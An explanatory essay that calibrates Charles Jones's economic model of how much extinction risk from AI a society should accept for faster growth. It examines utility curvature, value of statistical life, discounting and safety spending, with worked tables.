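In this example, γ = 2, v = 6 and the discount rate r is 2%. Jones gets r by adding 1% a year for mortality and 1% for time preference net of births. Growth is 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and AI does not affect how long people live.

1. The ceiling term, ū/r, is 7/0.02 = 350.
2. Without AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so welfare is 350 − 25 = 325.
3. With AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.33, so welfare is 350 − 8.33 = 341.67.
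4. The cutoff is δ* = 1 − 325/341.67, or 4.9%.

If its only alternative is to give up AI for good, a society with these preferences should accept a 4% risk of extinction to raise growth from 2% to 10%, but refuse a 6% risk. The welfare gain that sets this cutoff is only about 5%, which may seem tiny for a fivefold increase in growth, but the yearly figures explain why it is so small.

| Years from now | Consumption without AI (today = 1) | Consumption with AI | Utility without AI | Utility with AI |
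|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 6.33 | 6.86 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 148 | 6.63 | 6.99 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 22,000 | 6.86 | 7.00 |

After 50 years, people with AI consume about 55 times as much as people without it, but their utility is only 5% higher. The utility gap is widest after about 20 years and then narrows, because ordinary growth slowly brings people without AI toward the same maximum utility.

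### Why unlimited consumption adds so little

In the singularity case, AI delivers unlimited consumption at once. The shortfall disappears and welfare is exactly 350. The cutoff is then 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. For any γ above 1, and with no change in mortality, the same steps give Jones's general formula, in which g₀ is growth without AI:

δ* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r]

The first factor is the share of the ceiling that people are missing today. In the worked case they have 6 points out of 7, so it is 1/7. The second factor allows for the part of this gap that ordinary growth would close anyway. With g₀ and r both at 2%, it is a half, and half of 1/7 is 7.1%. If there were no growth without AI, the second factor would be 1, the cutoff would be 14.3%, and the discount rate would drop out as in Ord's rule. (With log utility or less curvature, a singularity would justify any risk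 short of certain extinction.)

In a 2024 interview for SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, Jones said that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity" (*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*). In the worked case, 10% growth is about two-thirds as good, because it removes 16.67 of the 25 missing points. Still, going from 10% to infinite growth raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points.

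One objection is that AI might raise the ceiling itself. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicines or electronics. New products may let people live better than any amount of the old ones could. If a singularity also raised the ceiling ū by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, welfare would be 385 and the cutoff would more than double, to 15.6%. What people pay for safety today is little evidence of how good life could become, so this part of the result depends more on the shape of the formula than on data.

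One attraction of the ceiling is that it limits the total risk from repeated gambles. Suppose society faces several dangerous technologies in a row and accepts each one at its cutoff. The chance of surviving all of them is the product of the welfare ratios. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving welfare at the start divided by welfare at the end. If the gains come only from consumption and the gambles come close together, the total risk cannot exceed 7.1%. Without a ceiling, society could keep finding gains large enough to justify another gamble until one killed everybody.

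### Who gets the gains

Jones assumes that everyone has the same consumption and benefits equally from AI. If only half the population got the faster growth and the other half stayed at 2%, average welfare with AI would be 333.33. The cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 2.5% for the population as a whole, and to zero for the half that stayed at 2%.

Even with equal growth rates, poorer people should accept more risk than richer people. With the same utility function, the cutoff is 10% for somebody who consumes half the average and 2.4% for somebody who consumes twice the average. In the SIEPR interview, Jones suggests that poorer countries may be more willing than the United States to accept the risk. Jones also worries about who makes the decision, because the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate much more risk than the average person. According to the 2025 slides, AI companies in a race also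 bear only part of the danger they create. A planner's cutoff therefore doesn't predict what companies will do if left alone.

### Waiting and paying for safety

The model also allows only two choices, adopting AI now or never adopting it. Suppose the risk is 3% today and would fall to 1% after ten years of safety work, with ordinary growth in the meantime. With the numbers from the worked case, the expected value is 331.4 points for adopting AI now, 325 for never adopting it, and 333.4 for waiting ten years. Waiting is therefore best, even though 3% is well below the cutoff. It remains better than adopting now as long as the delay brings the risk below about 1.7%.

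Houlden's post includes a similar exercise for the first model, in which a six-month pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. AI growth is 30% a year here, so a delay forgoes a lot of growth. The pause raises welfare only when utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the best length of pause if the risk keeps falling as society waits, and at first found that pausing was rarely worthwhile. In August 2025, Houlden reported that this code had mistakenly settled on local optima and that corrected code finds pauses worthwhile in further cases.

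*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), a follow-up paper, assumes that AI will be developed and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. In the baseline, there is a one-time risk of 1%, half of which is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, even if future generations are given no weight. A risk well below the 4.9% cutoff can therefore still justify heavy spending to reduce it. The effectiveness of safety spending is a guess, but spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the scenarios that Jones tries.

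### Deaths, extinction and population

Jones's formula treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, even though it includes future generations. This is because it assumes that the population grows at a fixed rate whatever its starting size, so if a tenth of humanity died, every later generation would be a tenth smaller too. In reality, the population would probably recover eventually, whereas extinction is permanent, so the formula probably understates how much worse extinction is.

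Faster population growth is another possible benefit of AI. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), argues that an AI able to transform medicine and the economy could surely change the birth rate as well. In a version of the model where AI lengthens lives, the cutoff is about 30%. If AI also doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff rises to 52%. If the population grows faster still, almost any risk becomes acceptable, because total welfare rises in proportion to the number of people and has no ceiling.

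To avoid this, harsimony tries utility functions in which extra people count for less as the population grows. A logarithmic one gives a cutoff of 36%, and a more sharply curved one gives 8%. The 36% is hard to trust because it comes from setting the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, on the grounds that shifting a utility function changes nothing. But extinction also scores zero, so only population growth adds to welfare, and the people alive today add nothing. ū solves the same problem for consumption. When harsimony put today's actual population into the more curved version, the cutoff stayed at 8% almost regardless of population growth.

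### Jones's caveats and the published version

Jones presents the models as a way to see which assumptions matter, and told SIEPR that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. The working paper says the answer depends on parameters nobody can measure precisely. A less discussed simplification is that the gamble has only two outcomes, extinction or 10% growth forever. If there were a 50% chance that AI would leave growth at 2%, with the same risk of extinction, the cutoff would be 2.5%, the same as when only half the population benefits.

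The 4.9% figure comes from the November 2023 working paper. The journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), has essentially the same abstract, but Jones had revised the second model by the time Houlden summarised it in April 2024. In the revised model, people discount their own future at one rate and the planner discounts the welfare of later generations at another. The journal lists the social discount rate among the article's subjects, which suggests that the published version includes this change.

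The revision lowers the cutoff for gains in consumption. In the 2025 slides, Jones puts it at 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3. The worked case gives a similar cutoff, about 2.2%, if we assume that the number of births is constant, people discount their own lives at 2% including mortality, and the planner discounts later generations at 1%. The cutoff falls because more of the weight goes to people born far in the future, who would be rich even without AI and have little to gain from it. A cutoff quoted from Jones is ambiguous unless the version is given, since the same γ and v can produce either 4.9% or about 2%.

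## Choosing the curvature of utility

The choice of γ moves the cutoff much more than the choice between the two versions of Jones's model. The table below uses the 2023 version and changes only γ in the worked case. As before, we reset ū each time to keep v at 6.

| γ | Ceiling on utility | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | None | Any risk | Any risk |
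| 0.9 | None | 56% | Any risk |
| 1 (log) | None | 36% | Any risk |
| 1.25 | 10 | 17% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 6.33 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 6.11 | 0.14% | 0.18% |

"Any risk" means any risk short of certain extinction. Jones uses γ = 1.01 in place of log utility, which gives an acceptable extinction risk of 35% for 10% growth and 93% for a singularity.

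The cutoff falls as γ rises for two reasons. A higher γ lowers the ceiling on utility, so people today are already closer to it. Unlimited consumption could raise utility by a third at γ = 1.5, but only by a twelfth at γ = 3. Ordinary growth also closes more of the remaining gap. In discounted terms, it leaves two-thirds of the gap for a singularity to close at γ = 1.5 and one-third at γ = 3. Small errors in γ matter most when γ is low. Going from 1 to 1.5 lowers the cutoff for 10% growth by 26 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 lowers it by less than one point.

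The model breaks down in the first row. When γ is below 1, utility eventually grows at (1 − γ) times the growth rate of consumption. With γ = 0.8 and 10% growth, utility grows by 2% a year, which exactly offsets the discount rate. The sum over all future years is then infinite, and no finite loss can outweigh it. This happens whenever γ is at or below 1 − r/g, so with a discount rate of 1% it happens even at γ = 0.9.

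Jones's first model, in which the danger builds up year by year, is just as sensitive to γ. At an annual risk of 1%, the planner with log utility accepts a total risk of one in three for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2 the planner accepts only 4%, and with γ = 3 only 2%, for a 27% rise in consumption. In this model, γ affects how long to run the AI but not whether to switch it on, because v today is 6 whatever γ is. At an annual risk of 2%, the planner refuses to start in all three cases.

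### Hours of work

If extra consumption quickly lost its value, people would respond to higher wages by working less. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) uses this to estimate γ. Suppose wages rise by 1%. An hour of work now buys 1% more, which is a reason to work longer. But the worker is also 1% richer, so each extra dollar is worth γ% less. For someone with no other income, the two effects cancel out when γ is 1, and hours fall when γ is above 1.

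Most studies find that hours worked fall little, if at all, when wages rise, so γ can't be very high. Chetty calculated γ from 33 sets of estimates, for groups that included prime-age men, married women and retired people, and got a mean of 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78.

These figures assume that working doesn't change how much people want to consume. If consumption makes long hours more bearable, people might keep working hard even with a high γ. Chetty bounds this effect using the drop in consumption when people lose a job, become disabled or retire, which he takes to be at most 15%. Using the full 15% raises the mean γ to 0.97. For γ to be well above 2, hours would have to fall more sharply when wages rise than any of the 33 sets of estimates implies.

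### Gambles over a lifetime's income

A more direct method is to offer people imaginary gambles. Barsky, Juster and colleagues did this in *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity* (1997), using the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of people in their fifties and their spouses. Respondents imagined choosing between a job that guaranteed their current income for life and one with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. Interviewers then repeated the question, raising the possible cut to a half for those who chose the risky job and lowering it to a fifth for those who refused it.

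Each answer limits the possible values of γ. With γ = 2, doubling income gives a utility of 6.5 and cutting it by a third gives 5.5, so a gamble with equal chances of each averages 6, the same as today's income. With log utility (γ = 1), the break-even cut is a half. In 1992, about 76% of some 11,600 respondents refused the gamble with a cut of a third, which implies that their γ is above 2.

The answers are noisy. Of 693 people who faced the gambles again in 1994, almost half changed risk category. Some people may also have refused the gambles because they preferred to keep their existing job. From 1998, respondents instead imagined that a doctor had told them to move because of allergies, and chose between two new jobs. *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2008) used the repeated answers to separate lasting preferences from noise. Its estimates imply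 a median γ of about 6.3, and that people differ less than the raw answers suggest. Almost a quarter of the 1992 respondents gave answers consistent with a γ below 2, but only about 6% of people have a γ that low in the fitted distribution.

Barsky and colleagues found that people who accepted more risk in the survey were also more likely to smoke, drink, lack insurance and own stocks. The measure explained only a small fraction of these differences, but the correlations show that the answers contain some information.

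This evidence also comes from a survey, so a model calibrated with it still depends on how people answer hypothetical questions and how those questions are worded. But the questions are easier than one about extinction, because people have some experience of gaining and losing income.

### Stock prices and saving

Stocks have historically paid much more than safe bonds, and standard models can explain why people don't buy more of them only if γ is very high. Economists call this the equity premium puzzle. In a 1985 paper on it, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott argued that 10 was a reasonable upper limit for γ. Later researchers who wanted a high value often cited them, and 10 became the most common choice in models that treat risk aversion separately from attitudes to time.

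Published estimates of relative risk aversion, which measures the curvature of utility, are probably too high. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies, all of which assume that people save until a dollar spent today is worth as much to them as a dollar invested and spent later. An earlier version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), reports a median estimate of 1.3 in economics and 17.8 in finance, where most studies rely on asset prices. Researchers are more likely to publish large, statistically significant estimates. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

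Saving behaviour provides a separate estimate of γ. When interest rates rise, people who don't mind uneven consumption postpone more of it. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures this response and equals 1/γ under CRRA utility. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, examined 2,735 estimates from 169 studies and found that researchers too often discard negative and insignificant ones, which raises the average by about 0.5. Havranek's 2013 working paper gives a corrected average of about 0.3 to 0.4 for people who own assets, so γ is roughly 2.5 to 3.3. The corrected average from economy-wide data is zero, which, taken literally, would make γ infinite and the cutoff zero.

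Selective reporting makes γ look too high in studies of risk and too low in studies of saving. In studies of saving, γ is the inverse of the estimated elasticity, so overstating a true elasticity of 1/3 by 0.5 makes a γ of 3 look like 1.2. When taking γ from a single published paper, it helps to check which kind of study the paper reports.

### One number for three attitudes

In the CRRA formula, γ measures how much people dislike risk, how much they dislike consumption that varies over time, and how much less a dollar is worth to a rich family than to a poor one. There is no reason for the three to be equal. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) measured them separately in a telephone survey of 278 Americans, 207 of whom answered again six months later. For risk, it asked people to choose between two jobs. For time, it asked whether they would rather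 pay for something now or pay more in a year, when their income might have doubled. For inequality, it asked whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to one family than a larger sum would to a family with twice the income.

The median γ was only 0.6 for time, but much higher for a measure based on gifts to grown children. People who were more averse to risk tended to be somewhat more averse to inequality, with a correlation of about 0.3, but attitudes to time were almost unrelated to either. Barsky and colleagues had also found essentially no correlation between attitudes to risk and time.

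The next table converts the main estimates into cutoffs for 10% growth.

| Evidence | γ | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work, simple case (Chetty) | 0.71 | Any risk |
| Hours of work, full adjustment (Chetty) | 0.97 | 41% |
| Risk, economics studies (Elminejad and colleagues) | 1 | 36% |
| Risk, finance studies (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2 to 7 | 4.9% to 0.3% |
| Saving by people with assets (Havranek) | 2.5 to 3.3 | 2.9% to 1.5% |
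| Value of money to richer and poorer families (Kimball and colleagues, 2024) | 2.3 to 3.0 | 3.6% to 1.9% |
| Gambles that could double income (Kimball and colleagues, 2024) | 6.6 | 0.3% |
| Gambles that could add 20% to income (Kimball and colleagues, 2024) | 24.4 | 0.02% |

Chetty's two averages differ by only 0.26, but using one would justify accepting almost certain extinction, while using the other gives a maximum acceptable risk of 41%. Treating both as "about 1", as labour economists can, would therefore hide a large difference in acceptable extinction risk.

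To choose the curvature, it helps to know which of the three attitudes the cutoff depends on. In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a form of utility with one parameter for risk and another for time, now called Epstein–Zin preferences. The studies that Elminejad and colleagues collected all separate the two, mostly by using these preferences. In the 2022 version of their paper, they warn that an average risk aversion of 1 doesn't justify log utility, because log utility also requires the elasticity of substitution over time to be 1, and the best estimate is about a third.

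In Jones's one-time gamble all the risk is over at once, so it is simple to separate dislike of risk from the falling value of extra consumption. We add up welfare over time as before, with a γ that reflects only how fast that value falls. We then represent any further dislike of risk by, for example, taking the square root of each total before weighting it by its probability. In the worked case, this lowers the cutoff from 4.9% (1 − 325/341.67) to 2.5% (1 − √(325/341.67)).

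But people with this extra caution would also pay more for safety. With the square root, their VSL is twice as high as the utility curve alone implies. To keep v at the observed 6, we have to lower today's utility from 6 to 3. Welfare is then 175 without AI and 191.67 with it, and the cutoff is 1 − √(175/191.67), or 4.4%, which is nearly the original figure. (With log utility, the same adjustment lowers the cutoff from 36% to 29%.) Once the model matches what people pay for safety, a separate dislike of risk makes little difference at γ = 2, and the cutoff depends mostly on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

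I would therefore give less weight to estimates from gambles and stock prices, which may mostly reflect caution. Chetty argues that if γ is below 2 in people's working lives, something other than the falling value of money must explain most of their reluctance to take risks. The question about two families seems closest to what the model needs, because it involves neither risk nor delay, only how much money matters to people who already have more of it. But the sample was small, and respondents gave more weight to whichever family had an income like their own, which is why there are two estimates, 2.3 and 3.0.

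On this reading, a γ of 2 is a sensible central value. It is about the highest value consistent with Chetty's evidence and slightly below the estimates from saving and from the two families. A calculation that uses it should also include the cutoffs for a γ of 1.5 (10%) and a γ of 3 (1.9%).

### Why small gambles mislead

The last two rows of the table come from the same people, whose answers implied an average γ of 6.6 when the risky job could double their income and 24.4 when it could add only 20%. If CRRA utility described their choices, the two averages would be the same.

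The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that the problem goes beyond CRRA. Under expected utility theory, anyone who is noticeably cautious about modest gambles must be absurdly cautious about large ones. Suppose a person with $40,000 refuses a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100. Many people would refuse, and that seems reasonable. But with CRRA utility, refusing implies a γ of at least 36, so the person must also refuse an even chance of losing $800 or winning any sum, however large. In Jones's formula, a γ of 36 gives a cutoff of about 0.01%.

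People who refuse the small toss presumably dislike losses for some reason other than the diminishing value of extra money. Chetty suggests one in *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*. Some spending, such as housing, is hard to change. After a moderate fall in income, people stay in the same home and cut their other spending sharply, whereas after a large fall they move. Moderate losses therefore hurt more than their size would suggest, and people are more averse to moderate changes in income than to very large ones.

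Estimates from smaller gambles will thus tend to make γ too high and the cutoff too low. Even the largest gambles in these surveys only doubled a person's income. In the worked case, AI doubles income within seven years, and income continues to grow after that.

### Consumption nobody has had

After 50 years in the worked case, people with AI consume 55 times as much as people without it. Jones notes that American living standards are already around 50 times those of the least developed countries, and that American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Comparing what people at different incomes pay for safety gives a further check on γ over part of this range. But the ceiling on utility is an assumption about how people would live if they consumed 55 times as much as today's average American, and nobody has observed even one such person, let alone a whole society of them,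 routinely choosing between more consumption and more safety.

Suppose γ is 2 until consumption reaches ten times today's level, and utility is logarithmic from then on. No evidence from people with less than ten times today's average consumption could distinguish this curve from one with γ = 2 throughout. The table below compares these two curves and the reverse case, in which utility is logarithmic at first and γ is 2 later. Each curve is smooth where γ changes, and v is 6 today in every row.

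| Up to ten times today's consumption | Beyond that | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| γ = 2 | Log | 8.3% | Any risk |
| Log | γ = 2 | 17% | 25% |
| Log | Log | 36% | Any risk |

For 10% growth, the curvature of utility over the first tenfold rise in consumption matters more than the curvature beyond it. That is fairly reassuring, because we have at least some evidence about that range. But in the singularity case, two curves that are identical up to ten times today's consumption give an acceptable risk of 7.1% in one case and any risk short of certainty in the other. Better data on present behaviour can't settle which curve is right, so a figure for the singularity case should come with a statement that it assumes a ceiling on utility.

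The arguments for a ceiling are mostly indirect. harsimony points out that investors who follow log utility end up with portfolios that most people find too risky, but suggests this may be because the strategy is sensitive to mistakes about probabilities. That explanation has nothing to do with how good life could be at very high consumption. Jones finds it "unappealing" that log utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity, and notes that economists generally prefer a γ above 1. I share Jones's reaction, but using it to choose γ relies on a judgement about acceptable extinction risk that calibration was supposed to derive from other evidence.

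## Setting the value of life

In Jones's model, the cutoff depends on how close people already are to the ceiling on utility, and v, the value of a year of life, helps to set that distance. With γ = 2 and the growth and discount rates of the worked case, the formula for 10% growth shrinks to

δ* = 1/(3v + 2.5)

The cutoff is 8.7% if v is 3, 4.9% if v is 6 and 2.6% if v is 12, so doubling v roughly halves it. (With log utility, the cutoffs are 50%, 36% and 24%.) An error of a factor of two in v changes the cutoff slightly less than moving γ from 2 to 1.5 or 3 does.

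Jones gets a v of 6 by spreading a VSL of $10 million over 40 years and dividing by annual consumption of $40,000 a person. Both dollar figures now look low. A later paper by Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 a person in 2023. That change alone would cut v to 4.5 and raise the cutoff to about 6%, but official VSLs have also risen, which would push v back up.

### How economists estimate a VSL

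Most American estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wage data. Researchers collect data on workers' pay, education and occupation, along with the death rate in each kind of job, and estimate how much extra pay goes with extra danger when everything else is equal. If workers earn an extra $400 a year for facing an additional one-in-25,000 annual risk of death, the VSL is $10 million.

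The estimated VSL depends heavily on data quality. Errors in the death rates weaken the measured link between danger and pay, which pushes the VSL toward zero. Dangerous jobs also cause more injuries, so a study that leaves injuries out may count pay for the risk of injury as pay for the risk of death. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, prefer studies that use the US Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which counts every death at work instead of relying on a voluntary survey. Their preferred VSL is $9.6 million.

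Viscusi and Masterman also collected 953 wage-based estimates from 68 studies. The average was $13.0 million for the United States and $15.6 million for other countries, even though incomes in the foreign samples were about 30% lower. They think this is because researchers abroad treat the American figures as a benchmark and tend not to publish results that fall far from it.

Surveys are the main alternative. They ask people what they would pay for a small cut in risk, or have them choose between packages that differ in price and safety. A third approach uses purchases, such as cars with different safety records. *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, part of a 2025 OECD review, cites a car study that found VSLs between $1.9 million and $19.2 million, depending on the buyer's age.

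Selective publication could distort all of these figures. OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* cites one correction that lowers the average from wage studies by 70–80% and another that lowers the average from surveys by 90%. The OECD applies neither, because it doubts that the methods suit this kind of data. If v fell by three-quarters, to 1.5, the cutoff would be 14%. But Viscusi and Masterman found no statistically significant bias in the American studies that use the full count of deaths, so a correction that large seems too severe for the United States. Jones also cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, since people would give up their consumption to have it. That would make 1 the lowest possible value of v, which gives a cutoff of 18%.

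### What governments use

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a VSL of $14.1 million for 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The US Department of Transportation's regularly updated *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives a lower value for the United States, $8.5 million in 2022 dollars.

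The table divides these figures by the 40.7 remaining years that a 40-year-old American can expect to live, then by consumption of $56,000. The cutoffs use the rounded values of v.

| VSL | Amount | v | Cutoff for 10% growth (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, low | $6.6 million | 2.9 | 8.9% |
| OECD, United States | $8.5 million | 3.7 | 7.4% |
| HHS, central | $14.1 million | 6.2 | 4.7% |
| HHS, high | $21.5 million | 9.4 | 3.3% |

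So a v of about 6 is still reasonable, but only because the old VSL and the old consumption figure were too low by similar proportions. Anyone who updates one of them should update the other.

Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) will no longer put a money value on lives saved when it sets rules for fine particles and ozone, because it considers its past valuations too uncertain. Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, a Harvard explainer, objects that under long-standing federal guidance, agencies should quantify uncertain effects, for example by giving a range. A growth model cannot omit the value of life, because it needs some value for v to set ū.

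### Discounting a person's own future

Dividing $10 million by 40 assumes that people care as much about their 79th year as about the next one. If they care less about distant years, their VSL is spread over fewer full-value years, so each is worth more. HHS allows for this. Kearsley discounts the 40.7 remaining years at 3%, which reduces them to 23.1 and makes a year of life worth $611,000. The same discounting turns Jones's $10 million into about $433,000 a year, or nearly 11 times consumption of $40,000, and lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.9%.

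Jones leaves the 40 years undiscounted but includes time preference in the growth model, so the 4.9% treats people as patient in one place and impatient in the other. The next table makes the two consistent. It assumes that births equal deaths, in which case the effective discount rate r is simply time preference. (Mortality doesn't enter a second time, because the 40 years already allow for it.)

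| r | Cutoff with v fixed at 6 | v recalculated at the same rate | Cutoff with recalculated v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 7.6 | 2.8% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 9.1 | 3.4% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 10.8 | 3.2% |

With v fixed, greater impatience makes the gamble look better, because the distant future that extinction would destroy counts for less. But more impatient people with the same VSL must also value each year of life more highly, and over this range the two effects nearly cancel out. Changing the discount rate without adjusting v therefore produces a sensitivity that is mostly an artefact. This applies to people's impatience about their own lives, but not to a planner who gives less weight to later generations, since that is no reason to change v.

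### A test of the calibration

The VSL also provides a check on γ that doesn't involve gambles, hours of work or saving. In money, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c), its utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar. When consumption rises by 1%, the top of this fraction rises by 1/v percent, and the bottom falls by γ percent. The value of a year of life therefore rises by

γ + 1/v percent

With v at 6, a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a statistical life (VSL) by about 1.2% for log utility, 2.2% for γ = 2 and 3.2% for γ = 3. Economists call this response the income elasticity of the VSL, and they have measured it many times because governments need it to adapt a VSL from one country or decade to another. Comparing these figures with the measured ones assumes that consumption rises in step with income and that richer people don't have many more years left to live.

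Viscusi and Masterman use wage data to estimate that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 in other countries. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) uses surveys instead and gets about 0.55 for affluent countries and 1.0 for poorer ones. The OECD gets elasticities mostly at or slightly above 1, using 3,870 estimates from 49 countries.

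Studies that follow one country over time tend to find a higher income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL). Costa and Kahn (2004) examined American wages from 1940 to 1980, when jobs became safer and workers richer. Viscusi and Masterman give Costa and Kahn's estimate as 1.5 to 1.7, and the OECD gives it as 1.5 to 2.0. James Hammitt and colleagues ran the same survey in China in 2005 and 2016 and found that the VSL had risen fast enough to imply an elasticity of 3.

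The table subtracts 1/v from each elasticity to get γ, then calculates the cutoff as before.

| Evidence | Elasticity | Implied γ | Cutoff for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages within the United States (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Any risk |
| Surveys in affluent countries (Masterman and Viscusi) | 0.55 | 0.4 | Any risk |
| The OECD's recommended value | 1.0 | 0.83 | 80% |
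| American wages, 1940–1980 (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 14% to 6% |
| Repeated survey in China (Hammitt and colleagues) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.1% |

Most published estimates of the value of life are too low for γ = 2, and many are too low even for log utility. Taken at face value, they would justify taking enormous risks.

These estimates may be a poor guide for Jones's model. The model depends on how the value of life changes as a whole society gets richer, but most of the estimates compare richer and poorer people at about the same time. If researchers in poorer countries publish mainly results that resemble American ones, the estimates will also understate how quickly the VSL rises with income. Viscusi and Masterman try to correct for this, but it is hard to know how well the correction works.

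The studies over time have the opposite problem, because they attribute the effects of everything that changed to income. If people in China simply became more concerned about safety between 2005 and 2016, the true elasticity is below 3. Hammitt and colleagues also studied wages in Taiwan from 1982 to 1997, and their estimates fell from between 2 and 5 to between 0.65 and 0.91 once they accounted for workers choosing their own combination of pay and danger. Two Czech surveys five years apart gave 0.77. The OECD's own estimate from changes within countries is 1.6, with a very wide confidence interval of −1.5 to 4.8.

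Hall and Jones's 2007 paper on American health spending is sometimes cited for the opposing view. They argue that as people get richer, extra consumption loses its appeal faster than extra life does, so the value of life grows faster than income. The growing share of income that Americans spend on health is consistent with this. But their result comes from the same kind of utility function as the AI model, so it isn't an independent measurement of the elasticity.

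The formula with γ = 2 also fails badly for poor people. With ū at 7, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Hundreds of millions of people live on less than that and plainly don't think they would be better off dead. Log utility puts the zero point at about $100 a year. This flaw concerns low incomes, whereas AI would raise incomes from the top of the scale. But evidence from affluent countries also counts against γ = 2, since the elasticity there seems to be lower than in poor countries. If that pattern continued, utility would become less curved as people got richer, as in the earlier example where γ starts at 2 and utility later becomes logarithmic.

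This evidence is too weak to replace the evidence on γ from other sources, but it makes some values more plausible than others. A γ of 1.5 implies an elasticity of about 1.7, which is within Costa and Kahn's range, whereas a γ of 3 implies 3.2, and only the Chinese survey comes close to that. So if we keep 2 as the central value, the 10% cutoff for γ = 1.5 deserves more weight than the 1.9% cutoff for γ = 3.

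### From job risks to extinction risks

A VSL is a rate of exchange between money and very small risks of death. The EPA warns that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The rate should change as the risk grows, and we can calculate by how much if Jones's utility function is right. The table shows what permanent change in consumption would balance a one-time risk of death, ignoring growth and taking γ = 2 and v = 6.

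| Risk of death | Simple VSL rule (6 × risk) | Largest cut people would accept to avoid it | Smallest rise they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 15% | 90% | 47% | No rise is enough |

For a risk of one in 10,000, the kind that wage studies measure, all three columns match. At a 10% risk, people would give up 38% of their consumption to avoid it but would want three times as much consumption to accept it. The last column applies to the AI bargain, so multiplying the value of a statistical life by a 10% risk would greatly understate the compensation people need.

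Economists faced a version of this problem during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the OECD review, Hammitt argued that large risks call for a lower value per life, because people run out of money. Jonathan Colmer argued for a higher value, because people demand more to accept a danger than they would pay to avoid it. In the table, Hammitt's argument holds for the column on what people would pay, and Colmer's for the column on what they would demand.

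The table is still based on the assumption that a 5% risk is 500 times as bad as a risk of one in 10,000. Expected utility theory requires this, but no wage study can test it. In surveys, the VSL falls sharply as the risk reduction gets larger, but that could be a real preference or the familiar insensitivity to small probabilities. If people overreact to tiny risks at work, wage studies make v too high and the cutoff too low. If people see a risk of several percent as different in kind, with a dread that no job involves, wage studies make v too low and the cutoff too high. It's hard to say which effect is larger, even with a more precise VSL.

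### How much to spend on safety

A value of life can also guide decisions about AI without an estimate of what AI is worth, as in Jones's follow-up paper on safety spending, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper is now a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and Jones presented it in slides in July 2025.

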